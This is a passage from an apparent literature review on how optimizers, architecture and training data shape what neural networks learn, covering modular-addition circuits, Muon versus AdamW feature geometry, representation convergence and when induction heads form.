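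With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbor 0.998, too close to choose between reliably. Nanda and colleagues' network therefore used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbor about −2. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed the other frequencies instead. They found broadly the same algorithm in networks with other depths, moduli and fractions of the data used for training.

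### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this algorithm the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*, and they found that changing the architecture can lead a network to learn a different one. The clock has to multiply a function of one input by a function of the other, which attention can do. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59 with constant attention, which weights every position equally regardless of content. These networks still placed the numbers on circles, but they used a method that the paper calls the pizza.

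The pizza averages the two points. In the clock-face example, the midpoint of (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1) is (0.25, 0.07). It lies at an angle of 15°, half the angle for 1, and every other pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the center. The network finds the right line by taking absolute values, which a feed-forward layer can easily do. Its score for the answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

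For 10 and 3 the extra factor is 0.26, so the right answer still scores highest, but by a smaller margin. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, the factor is 0 and all the answers score the same. Networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, it got 32.8% of the answers right, compared with 91.4% with three circles. A clock network with three circles got all of them right.

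Complete networks of both kinds answer every question correctly, so Zhong and colleagues used the gradients of the output scores to tell them apart. In a pizza network, a score responds the same way to a change in either input's embedding, because averaging weights the two equally. The researchers measured this symmetry at 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network.

They then mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, networks switched from pizzas to clocks, and wider networks needed a larger share before they switched. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. The networks stayed accurate when the architecture changed, but many no longer learned the circuit that Nanda and colleagues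 had found.

Clock and pizza networks look alike when described more abstractly. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined a pizza network with p = 59. If a neuron with frequency 15 responds to one number, it also responds to numbers about four places away, since 59/15 is 3.93. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to an evenly spaced set, and groups with different spacings together leave one candidate. The Chinese remainder theorem identifies a number from its remainders in a similar way. Clock networks also narrow down the answer this way, so whether the mechanism survives the change of architecture depends partly on how detailed the description is.

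### Muon on the same task

Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, varied the optimizer instead. Wang trained one-layer transformers on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. In this version, Muon orthogonalizes the momentum matrix and then multiplies it by a scale factor

γ = √max(1, n_out/n_in)

where n_out and n_in are the matrix's numbers of outputs and inputs. Wang switched the two operations on and off separately, in a two-by-two design, but used AdamW in place of the version with neither. In every variant, AdamW trained the embeddings and the output layer.

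Wang recorded when test accuracy first reached 95% (first crossing) and when it reached that level and stayed there for the rest of the run (sustained grokking). The table gives means over five seeds at a learning rate of 0.001.

| Variant | First crossing (step) | Sustained grokking (step) | Largest singular value | Fourier spectrum of embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 | 5.5 | nearly uniform |
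| Orthogonalization only | 1,744 | 1,744 | 6.2 | nearly uniform |
| Scale factor only | 3,088 | 4,932 | 11.0 | concentrated |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 | 15.9 | concentrated |

Wang concludes that orthogonalization produces Muon's advantage and that the scale factor can be removed. Removing the scale factor was a mild test, because γ already equals 1 for any matrix with no more outputs than inputs. How much orthogonalization speeds up the first crossing also depends on the learning rate. At 0.003, the highest rate in Wang's sweep, the variant without orthogonalization first crossed at step 938, close to step 881 for Muon and step 838 for AdamW.

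The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. Wang's full Muon used five rounds of the polynomial that approximates orthogonalization. With one round, networks first crossed 95% sooner, at step 1,544, but did not sustain it until step 3,136. Full Muon was less stable in a separate four-seed sweep at the same learning rate than in the table. Its mean first crossing was again at step 1,856, but sustained grokking came only at step 4,744. On subtraction, AdamW was faster than five-round Muon, with or without the scale factor.

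The difference in singular values partly follows from the update rules. Every singular value of an orthogonalized update is about 1, so before scaling, a Muon step changes the largest singular value of the weights by at most about the learning rate. AdamW instead limits the change to each weight. If all the entries of a 128-by-128 matrix change by the same amount, its largest singular value can change by 128 times that amount. At equal learning rates, Muon would therefore tend to produce smaller singular values even if both optimizers produced the same circuit.

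The Fourier spectrum is more direct evidence of a different solution, since a few strong frequencies characterize the circuit that Nanda and colleagues described. Wang measured how concentrated the spectrum was with an index, which was 0.085 for AdamW and 0.022 for Muon. If the index is the usual sum of squared shares, these values correspond to about 12 equally strong frequencies for AdamW and 45 for Muon, out of 48 possible.

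A flat spectrum could also mean that the embeddings had kept their random starting pattern. To test this, Wang measured how far the embeddings had moved relative to their initial size, and got about 0.99 for Muon and 1.00 for AdamW. But this does not rule out a leftover random pattern, because weight decay can shrink an embedding almost to nothing without changing its direction, which would also give a relative change close to 1.

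Wang acknowledges that the index is coarse. It averages over the whole embedding, so it would look flat even if each neuron used a single frequency, as long as different neurons used different ones. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes how a similar measurement misled researchers about modular multiplication. Networks that had learned to multiply appeared to use all frequencies because researchers had applied the Fourier transform suited to addition. In the basis suited to multiplication, the spectrum was sparse, and the networks were using discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so multiplying them means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5.

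Wang's transform is the natural one for addition, so the same mistake is unlikely. Still, a spectrum can fail to show what matters to performance. In one Muon-trained network, Janati and colleagues tracked the frequencies at which the final internal features varied with a + b. The five strongest frequencies were the same before and after the network's test accuracy collapsed.

Wang's results come from one small architecture and one family of tasks. They make it plausible that Muon leads to a different circuit for addition than AdamW does, but nobody has yet reverse-engineered the Muon circuit as Nanda and colleagues did the AdamW one.

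### Equal perplexity, different rank

Researchers cannot yet read the complete algorithm of a language model from its weights, so they compare summary properties of its features. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, measured how many directions the activations inside a feed-forward block use. They recorded these activations over many tokens and divided their variance among perpendicular directions. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, then

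soft rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

hard rank = 1/Σ pᵢ²

With four equal shares, both ranks are 4. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the soft rank is 2.56 and the hard rank is 1.92. The hard rank falls further because it squares the shares, which gives more weight to the dominant direction.

Jha and Reagen trained GPT-2-style models with a base size of 160 million parameters at eight feed-forward widths D, and fitted the hard and soft ranks of the models' features as proportional to D^β. For rare tokens, which make up about a third of the text, the hard-rank exponent β was 0.44 under AdamW and 1.02 under Muon, so doubling the width multiplied the hard rank by about 1.4 and 2.0, respectively. The soft-rank exponents were 0.62 under AdamW and 1.03 under Muon. These exponents do not measure how the loss changes with width.

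The gap also appeared in models with a base size of 350 million parameters, where the hard-rank exponents for rare tokens were 0.39 and 1.13. Tuning the learning rate did not close the gap. The ordering of the exponents is better established than their exact values, because the power law often fitted AdamW's results poorly, explaining 66% of the variance for rare tokens and only 34% for all tokens together.

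Jha and Reagen tested whether AdamW's exponents were low only because it learns more slowly. They trained AdamW for 12,000 steps and Dion, an optimizer that orthogonalizes a low-rank version of the update, for 6,000. The two reached similar perplexity (the exponential of the loss) across the widths, but the hard-rank exponent for all tokens was 0.03 for AdamW and 0.50 for Dion. AdamW's exponent had been 0.29 after 6,000 steps, so the extra training lowered it.

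Models with equal perplexity can therefore have quite different feature geometry, and slow convergence does not explain AdamW's low exponents. However, the matched comparison did not include Muon, and AdamW trained on twice as much text as Dion, which may also have affected the geometry.

Jha and Reagen also compared the effect of the optimizer with that of an architectural change, cutting the number of attention heads from 12 to 6 at a fixed parameter count. The optimizer had the larger effect on the exponents in 28 of 30 comparisons. But they defined the optimizer's effect as the gap between AdamW and the best of the other optimizers, which makes that result more likely.

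Two networks can differ in rank and still compute the same function. Suppose two features have equal variance in one network, while in another the first feature is three times as large. The variance shares in the second network are 0.9 and 0.1, so its hard rank is 1.22 instead of 2. If the second network's next layer multiplies the first feature by a third, the two networks compute exactly the same function.

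### Paths between AdamW and Muon solutions

Another way to compare two trained networks is to treat each as a point in the space of all possible weights and look for a path between them along which the loss stays low. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* with GPT-2 models of about 30 and 50 million parameters, tuning AdamW and Muon separately. Reordering a network's neurons or attention heads does not change what it computes, so they first aligned the two networks. They then connected the networks with two straight segments and trained the weights at the bend to keep the loss low along the path.

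Two networks trained with the same optimizer were almost perfectly connected, with the loss along the path between them rising on average by at most 0.06 above a straight line between the losses at the two ends. An AdamW network with a loss of 3.51 and a Muon network with a loss of 3.48 were also connected, and the loss never exceeded 3.55 at the points Zhang and colleagues report along the path. Along the same path, the stable rank of a weight matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, rose steadily from 60.6 to 139.9.

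In these models, then, AdamW and Muon reached different parts of one connected low-loss region. Their solutions may still use different mechanisms, because the computation could change along the path between them, as the stable rank did.

In narrow networks, there may be no low-loss path between the solutions permitted by different optimizers. Zhang and colleagues constructed a dataset for a two-layer network with two hidden neurons and proved that, for some choices of weight decay, the zero-loss solutions permitted by AdamW and by Muon lie in separate regions. With squared-error loss, every path between these regions reaches a loss of at least 0.5.

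### Fine-tuning and robustness

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, found that the choice of optimizer has a practical consequence in fine-tuning, beyond its effect on geometry. They pretrained GPT-2 with AdamW and with Muon, and measured average stable ranks of 66 and 115, respectively. They then fine-tuned each model with different optimizers on mathematics, instruction following and code. For each optimizer, they tried a range of learning rates and compared the loss on the new task with the loss on the pretraining text, which rises as the model forgets.

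Fine-tuning with the optimizer used in pretraining gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting on all three tasks, for both models. AdamW also gave the best trade-off for fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, which had been pretrained with AdamW, on mathematics. No Muon-pretrained model of similar size was available to test.

Their explanation concerns the inputs to each layer. Fine-tuning does little damage if the change in a weight matrix, ΔW, hardly alters the layer's output on pretraining data. They therefore approximate the forgetting as

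forgetting ≈ ½ · average of ‖ΔW x‖²

where x is the layer's input on that data. An AdamW-style step changes each weight by a similar amount, so the most it can change an output is proportional to the sum of the inputs' absolute values. An input vector of length 1 has a sum of 1 if a single entry is active, and a sum of 10 if it is spread evenly over 100 entries. Models pretrained with AdamW have sparser inputs than models pretrained with Muon, so they are better protected against AdamW-style changes. Under four simplifying assumptions, Liu and colleagues prove that an optimizer from the same family is close to the best choice.

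They also found that Muon memorized more readily than AdamW. They trained models on a mixture of ordinary sequences and sequences with the tokens shuffled, which a model can only memorize. Given 128 tokens of a shuffled training sequence, the Muon model predicted the next token correctly 65.0% of the time and the AdamW model 55.8%. On ordinary sequences, AdamW was slightly ahead, at 90.1% against 88.9%. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) links Muon to a related weakness, a failure to share representations between closely related subtasks.

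By other measures, Muon's features look better. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained image classifiers and language models, tuning the learning rate separately for each optimizer. Models trained with Muon had the best average performance on corrupted images and on text with typing errors. When they froze the image features and trained a new classifier on top, Muon's features did at least as well as those of Adam and SGD. The soft rank of the hidden states, averaged over layers, was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam in GPT-2, and 6.9 with Muon and 1.9 with Adam in a vision transformer.

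Ruan and colleagues gave each optimizer the same training budget, so Muon's models may have been more robust simply because they had reached a lower loss. They also prove that Muon separates the classes by a wider margin than Adam at equal loss, but only for an idealized linear classifier. Muon's advantage in transfer may also depend on the amount of pretraining data, as it did in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*.

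### Do optimizers alter solutions, or do representations converge?

These results support the view of Pascanu and colleagues that optimizers change the kind of solution a network reaches. Pascanu and colleagues distinguish the functions an architecture can represent from the smaller set it can reach through training. For example, a recurrent network can in principle carry out any computation, but gradient descent may never find some of the required weights because the gradient vanishes. On this view, a claim about what an architecture can learn is incomplete unless it specifies the optimizer.

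Pascanu and colleagues ran only small experiments, which they present as close to thought experiments. In one, a network with a single hidden layer learned three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one after another. It forgot less with Shampoo, an optimizer that takes account of interactions between weights, than with SGD or AdamW, and its features had a lower effective rank. Ruan and colleagues also found that the optimizer affects rank, but they attribute Muon's better transfer to a higher rank, whereas Pascanu and colleagues argue that compact features leave more room for later tasks.

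Pascanu and colleagues consider the objection that a designer could get the same effects by changing how the network's weights are parameterized. They agree that the two approaches are closely related, but point out that someone fine-tuning a large pretrained model can change the optimizer and usually cannot change the architecture.

The opposing view is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data and modality (such as text or images). *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

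That evidence comes from neighbor overlap, according to Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) in *From Plato to Aristotle*. For each input, researchers list the other inputs that each model represents most similarly, then calculate what fraction of one model's list also appears on the other's. If two models share three of a sentence's five nearest neighbors, the overlap is 0.6. Shi and colleagues consider this a weaker criterion than the common representation that the hypothesis claims, since models can agree about neighbors but disagree about distances.

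Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a more demanding measure. In its linear form, for centered feature matrices X and Y with one row per input,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two sets of features match after a rotation and an overall rescaling. It falls when one feature is stretched relative to the others. If the two features in the earlier example are uncorrelated, the two networks have a CKA of 0.78, even though they compute the same function.

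*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, challenged the evidence for convergence. As summarized in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they argued that similarity scores can rise merely because models are larger or because researchers search over more pairs of layers. They corrected for this by estimating how much similarity would arise by chance. After the correction, neighbor overlap still increased with model size, but the increase in CKA largely disappeared, so they concluded that models converge only on local neighborhoods. Shi and colleagues reply that taking the maximum over layers before making the correction can itself remove the trend in CKA, so they consider global convergence an open question.

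Similar representations also do not guarantee similar behavior. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 language models, mainly using CKA, and reports that models with similar representations can reason differently.

Studies of optimizers mostly report ranks and singular values, while studies of convergence mostly report neighbor overlap and CKA. Two models could differ greatly in rank and still have high neighbor overlap. The convergence studies also provide little evidence about optimizers, which Simon and colleagues don't include in their list of varied conditions (seeds, widths, architectures, data and objectives). Whether a Muon-trained model would converge with AdamW-trained ones therefore remains open.

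## What sets when induction heads form?

The induction head is one of the few circuits that researchers can identify in an ordinary language model and track through training. It forms early in transformers with at least two layers, regardless of model size. When it forms depends mainly on how many tokens the model processes per update, and whether it forms at all depends on how often the training text repeats itself. None of the studies below compared optimizers, so the effect of switching from AdamW to Muon is unknown.

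### Two heads completing a pattern

If a text contains the tokens "blue kite" and later "blue" again, an induction head raises the probability that "kite" comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers do this together.

At each position, an attention head computes a query and compares it with the keys of that position and all earlier ones. The head copies information mostly from the positions whose keys best match the query.

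1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head makes each position attend to the one before it. The position of "kite" now holds a record that "blue" came before it, and the position of "fell" holds a record of "kite".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "blue" computes a query that matches any position with a record of "blue". The best match is the position of "kite".
3. The induction head copies "kite" from that position and raises its score as the next token.

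The second step uses the first step's record, so a standard transformer needs two layers to build the circuit, unless its single layer is extremely wide. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so researchers test for induction heads by showing the model a string of random tokens twice. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first copy.

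### The phase change and its architectural test

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this ability rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and then stayed level. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss curve had a visible bump.

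Two things that happen together need not be cause and effect, so they also changed the architecture. An ordinary head computes the key at position j from that position alone. In the modified version, each head can blend in the key from the position before:

k_j ← s·k_j + (1 − s)·k_(j−1)

Here, s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. The key at "kite" can now contain "blue" without help from another head, so one layer is enough for an induction head. With this change, one-layer models also became good at in-context learning, and deeper models did so earlier. The need to coordinate two heads therefore seems to explain part of the delay in ordinary transformers.

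Olsson and colleagues also removed induction heads from small trained models, which then lost much of their in-context learning. They say the evidence that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning is strong for small attention-only models and correlational for large ones. The conclusion also depends on what counts as in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that a different set of heads is mainly responsible when a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt.

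### A formula for the date

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is not a general constant, since other researchers have seen the heads form after as few as 64 million tokens. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a rule that covers such differences. They trained GPT-2-style models of 50 to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, with various batch and context sizes, and added six published Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they fitted three straight segments to the curve of the best prefix-matching score. They took the point where the first segment ends, and the score starts to climb, as the date of formation. A regression on 35 models gave

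U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

U is the number of updates before the heads form, B the number of sequences in a batch, and C the number of tokens in each sequence. With a context of 1,024 tokens and 16 sequences per batch, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences per batch, it gives about 780 updates, or 407 million tokens. With a larger batch, the heads therefore form after fewer updates but more tokens.

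Aoyama and colleagues trained six of these configurations with three seeds each. The table compares when induction heads formed, on average, with the formula's predictions. The measured values come from another table, which appears to use base-10 logarithms.

| Sequences per batch | Context (tokens) | Updates, formula | Updates, measured | Tokens, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
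| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The formula fits the broad trend but misses two plateaus. It predicts that doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 will reduce the number of updates needed by 35%, but the actual reduction was 11%. For quadrupling the batch size from 128 to 512, it predicts a 40% reduction, but the actual reduction was 16%. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that beyond a certain batch size the gradient is accurate enough that more data per update no longer helps.

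The reported correlation between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens before induction heads form is 0.986, but this overstates how well the formula works. Both numbers include the product of B and C, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million, so they would correlate strongly even if the formula predicted the number of updates badly. In a harder test, the formula was fitted to four-fifths of the models and used to predict the number of updates for the rest. It explained between 77% and 93% of the variance, which is still good for a rule with three constants.

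Model size had no detectable effect. The 95% confidence interval for a tenfold increase in size runs from 26% fewer updates to 33% more. The paper says the sizes span more than three orders of magnitude, but 50 million to 7 billion parameters is a factor of about 140. Every model above 350 million parameters is also a Pythia model. The Pythia models share a batch size and context length, and were trained on a different, more repetitive corpus than the others. Sizes can be compared cleanly within Pythia, but only those six models cover the far end of the batch-size range.

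The measured formation time also depends on the metric. When Aoyama and colleagues instead dated the heads by how often the model's top prediction completed the repeated string, the fitted constants changed, and the predicted time for a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024 was about 9,200 updates instead of 2,800. The attention pattern appears before the model starts giving correct answers.

By the standard set out at the start, this regularity survives, in restated form, a change of batch size or context length, because a formula with few constants predicts runs that weren't used to fit it. But the team trained all its own models with a learning rate of 0.0005, a weight decay of 0.1 and the same schedule. The constant e^13.26 may well reflect the effects of those settings, so a laboratory using a different learning rate or optimizer should not expect the same number.

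Forming induction heads sooner did not always produce a better model. With a context length of 1,024 and a fixed budget of a billion tokens, the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64. Larger batches made the heads form slightly earlier, but the model received fewer updates in total and ended with a higher loss.

### How much repetition the heads need

No induction heads formed with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. More than 95% of contexts this short contain no repeated pair of tokens, so a circuit for copying pairs would almost never help.

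To find the threshold, Aoyama and colleagues described repetition with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of those four, A and E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

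They trained 60 small models on artificial text with different combinations of the two. At a reliability of 0.1 the heads never formed, even when the frequency was 0.9. At a frequency of 0.1 they formed once the reliability reached 0.3. A text with few but dependable repeats can therefore produce the circuit where a text with the same number of repeated pairs, spread over many misleading repeats, does not. The fitted boundary is

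reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

which requires a reliability of 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01, and 0.20 at a frequency of 0.5.

This boundary does not hold for natural text. In 64-token windows, web text has an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07, well below the boundary, yet models trained on it formed induction heads. The repeats in web text are probably concentrated in a minority of very repetitive passages, whereas the artificial text spread them evenly.

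In a third experiment, the team varied the process that generated the tokens. When each token was independent of the one before it, no head developed the induction attention pattern, even with frequency and reliability both set to 0.9. Other measures detected some copying in those models, and the team could not explain it. Near the threshold, induction heads formed only when the vocabulary had word-like categories and a Zipfian distribution, in which a few tokens are very common and most are rare, as in human language.

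In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) tested how real training data affects when induction heads form. They estimated how much each training sample had contributed to a given head's induction score, using the gradients of the sample's loss and of the score. They retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters with the original settings and data order, but removed or duplicated the most influential samples, which made up at most a tenth of the data. Induction heads formed later when these samples were removed and earlier when they were duplicated, while removing or duplicating random samples made little difference. The most influential samples were highly repetitive and included XML, LaTeX, database rows and strings of meaningless characters.

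The heads eventually reached similar strength under every treatment. Even when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the samples while the heads were forming, the induction score kept rising. Influential samples also worked equally well whether they came from earlier or later in training. The circuit seems to form from ordinary text in general, with repetitive text affecting how fast it forms. This fits Aoyama and colleagues' finding that, in natural text, more repetition made the score climb faster but did not significantly change when it began to climb.

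In-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads in these interventions, which adds causal evidence for the link that Olsson and colleagues proposed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that repetitive samples might also improve in-context learning in another way.

A sample's influence can also change during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) report in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that the influence of induction patterns in text shifts suddenly at known transitions in a language model's development. Even when useful text is present throughout training, its effect depends on what the model has already learned.

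### When longer contexts delay the heads

Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads form earlier when contexts are longer. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) prove that longer contexts delay them in a synthetic task. The model receives N item-label pairs, followed by one of the items, and must output that item's label. They simplify the transformer until three numbers describe the whole circuit: how strongly the first head links each label to its item, how strongly the second head finds the matching label, and how strongly the output layer copies it.

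These three strengths grow in a fixed order, starting from the output:

1. Before training, attention averages everything in the context. The right label makes up a share of that average proportional to 1/N, so the output layer slowly learns to copy the average, in a time proportional to N.
2. The second head can then learn to look for the right label, but the untrained first head gives it a signal that is also proportional to 1/N. The two weak signals multiply, so this step takes a time proportional to N².
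3. Once both are in place, the first head receives a strong gradient and learns quickly.

For long contexts, the total time is therefore proportional to N², so doubling the number of pairs quadruples it. The order of the steps also helps explain why the ability appears suddenly, since the slow steps bring little benefit until the last one completes the circuit.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Muşat and colleagues' task, a longer context only adds wrong answers. In natural text, it also adds tokens to each update and repeated pairs to each sequence, and over most of the tested range these benefits outweigh the harder search. The small gain between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens in the table above may be where the benefits and the harder search begin to balance. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that still longer contexts could delay induction heads, but they are not sure the reversal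 is systematic. The theory assumes plain gradient descent on the whole data distribution from zero weights, so it makes no prediction about batch size or AdamW.

### In-context learning can give way to memory

A model can often answer either from its context or from what it has stored in its weights, and the training data affects which it learns to do. Chan and colleagues studied this in 2022 with transformers that were given a few labeled images and had to label another. In-context learning became stronger, and recall from the weights weaker, when examples of a class arrived in clusters, when images within a class varied more, and when the same label could refer to different classes. A Zipfian distribution of classes was the only change that produced both abilities. Recurrent networks trained on the same data did not learn in context, so the data alone was not sufficient.

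In-context learning may also be temporary. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on synthetic data where both in-context learning and recall from the weights gave correct answers. In-context learning appeared first, then faded as recall took over, while the training loss kept falling. It lasted longer with stronger regularization, which penalizes large weights much as weight decay does. In the language models of Olsson and colleagues, however, in-context learning stayed level after the phase change, probably because new text keeps introducing names and phrases that the weights cannot have stored.

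Even with the data fixed, the starting weights can affect which mechanism a transformer learns. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studied simplified transformers that could solve a task with any of several in-context circuits. The initial weights determined which circuit the model learned, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes. A new random seed could therefore change the mechanism even if the recipe stayed the same.

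State-space models replace attention with a fixed-size memory that each new token updates. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, trained a two-layer model of this kind on a synthetic induction task with sequences of 256 tokens, and it then solved sequences of a million tokens. Jelassi and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, found that transformers are better at copying long strings, because a fixed-size memory can hold only a limited amount. Induction can therefore survive the removal of attention, though with a different mechanism and tighter limits. These results do not show whether induction appears as abruptly or as early when such models train on text.

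### Induction heads and attention sinks in three larger models

Many attention heads in trained language models are attention sinks, which place most of their attention on the first token regardless of what that token is. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) asked whether sinks and induction heads form together. The study used public checkpoints of three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, which are ordinary dense transformers, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it gave the correct earlier token at least 50 times the attention it gave other tokens on average. The threshold for sinks was 30 times.

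| Milestone (training tokens) | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion or earlier |
| Sinks reach 10% of heads | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| Sinks reach 50% of heads | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
| Share of sinks at the end | 58% | 81% | 76% |

Xu concludes that in OLMo and OLMoE, sinks take 10 to 20 times as many tokens to form as induction heads. This ratio depends heavily on the milestone. At the 50% mark, it is 11 for OLMo, 21 for OLMoE and about 50 for Pythia. At the 10% mark, it is still 11 for OLMo but only 2 for OLMoE, while Pythia reached both milestones by the same checkpoint. The comparison is also uneven, because three heads will usually appear sooner than half of all heads.

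The gaps between checkpoints add further uncertainty. OLMoE's first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already contains at least five induction heads and a few sinks, so nobody can tell from these checkpoints exactly when those heads formed or whether the sinks came first. In OLMo, the third induction head appeared between 10 and 23 billion tokens and the sinks passed 50% between 117 and 264 billion, so the sinks could have taken anywhere from 5 to 26 times as many tokens.

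Such dates can be late, as in Pythia. Its strongest induction head was far below the threshold at 1.1 billion tokens and far above it at the next checkpoint, 6.3 billion. For Pythia's batch size and context length, Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that the rise starts at about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. Xu also found that the soft rank of the head's outputs, which measures how many directions they use, jumped from 2.6 to 27 by 0.5 billion tokens, well before the head showed the induction pattern. Every final induction head that Xu examined had a raised soft rank by the checkpoint where it passed the threshold, but heads with other functions showed the same rise.

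Sinks also appeared more abruptly in OLMo, where their share jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighboring checkpoints. In Pythia and OLMoE, it rose gradually over several checkpoints. In all three models, sinks appeared in the middle layers before the lower ones, and no head in the first two layers was a sink at any checkpoint.

Xu attributes the difference between Pythia and OLMo to their training data, and the difference between OLMo and OLMoE to the mixture-of-experts design. Neither comparison isolates a single factor. Pythia and OLMo also differ in architectural details, number of heads and length of training, which was 300 billion tokens for Pythia and 3 trillion for OLMo. OLMoE processed about 4 million tokens per update, twice as many as OLMo, and batch size is one of the two factors that change when induction heads form in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments. Xu lists the same web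 corpus, DCLM, for OLMo and OLMoE, but the Allen Institute for AI, which built both, says this version of OLMo was trained on a different corpus, Dolma. The three models show that the gap and the shape can vary, but not which factor is responsible.

### The function lasts longer than the heads

The phase-change account suggests that induction heads form and then stay. Xu measured the overlap between the first heads to pass the threshold and those above it at the end of training, dividing the number in both groups by the number in either. The overlap was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. In OLMo, heads only joined the circuit, but in Pythia and OLMoE, strong early heads also left it. OLMoE's two best induction heads at 20 billion tokens gave the correct token 165 and 156 times the average attention. By the end of training, those figures had fallen to 3 and 1.

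A head can stop showing the pattern and still contribute to the task, so Xu removed the fading heads and measured accuracy on a synthetic induction test. In Pythia, removing three of them lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points just after the circuit formed but did not lower it at the end of training, by which time they had become attention sinks. In OLMoE, one of the two heads that had once shown the pattern most strongly now attended to the earlier copy of the current token ("blue" in the example above) instead of the token after it. Removing it still lowered accuracy by 3 points.

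Another OLMoE head had done that job throughout and had never shown the induction pattern. Removing it also lowered the score by 3 points, compared with half a point for random heads in the same layer. The two-head circuit has no such step, so OLMoE may also perform induction in a way that a search for the standard pattern misses. The final models scored only 4% to 5% on this test, so these effects rest on a small number of correct answers.

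Each of the three models also comes from a single training run. In an earlier experiment with six seeds of a 51-million-parameter model, Xu found that the heads responsible for a given ability differed from seed to seed. If the developers trained Pythia or OLMoE again, different heads would probably fade.

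## Do models learn skills in the same order under different recipes?

Language models learn how common each word is before they learn which words follow one another, and they can copy text before they can translate it. This coarse order has held across random seeds, model sizes and three architectures. The order of individual skills varies more between models, and none of the studies of that order compared optimizers. The omission matters because, in networks simple enough to solve exactly, the optimizer determines which patterns the network finishes learning first.

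### Word frequencies first, then phrases

The broadest comparison is *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), which analyzes over 1,400 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The public models were all transformers, so the researchers also trained 18 small models: six transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models (a modern kind of recurrent network). The three architectures received the same text at the same steps.

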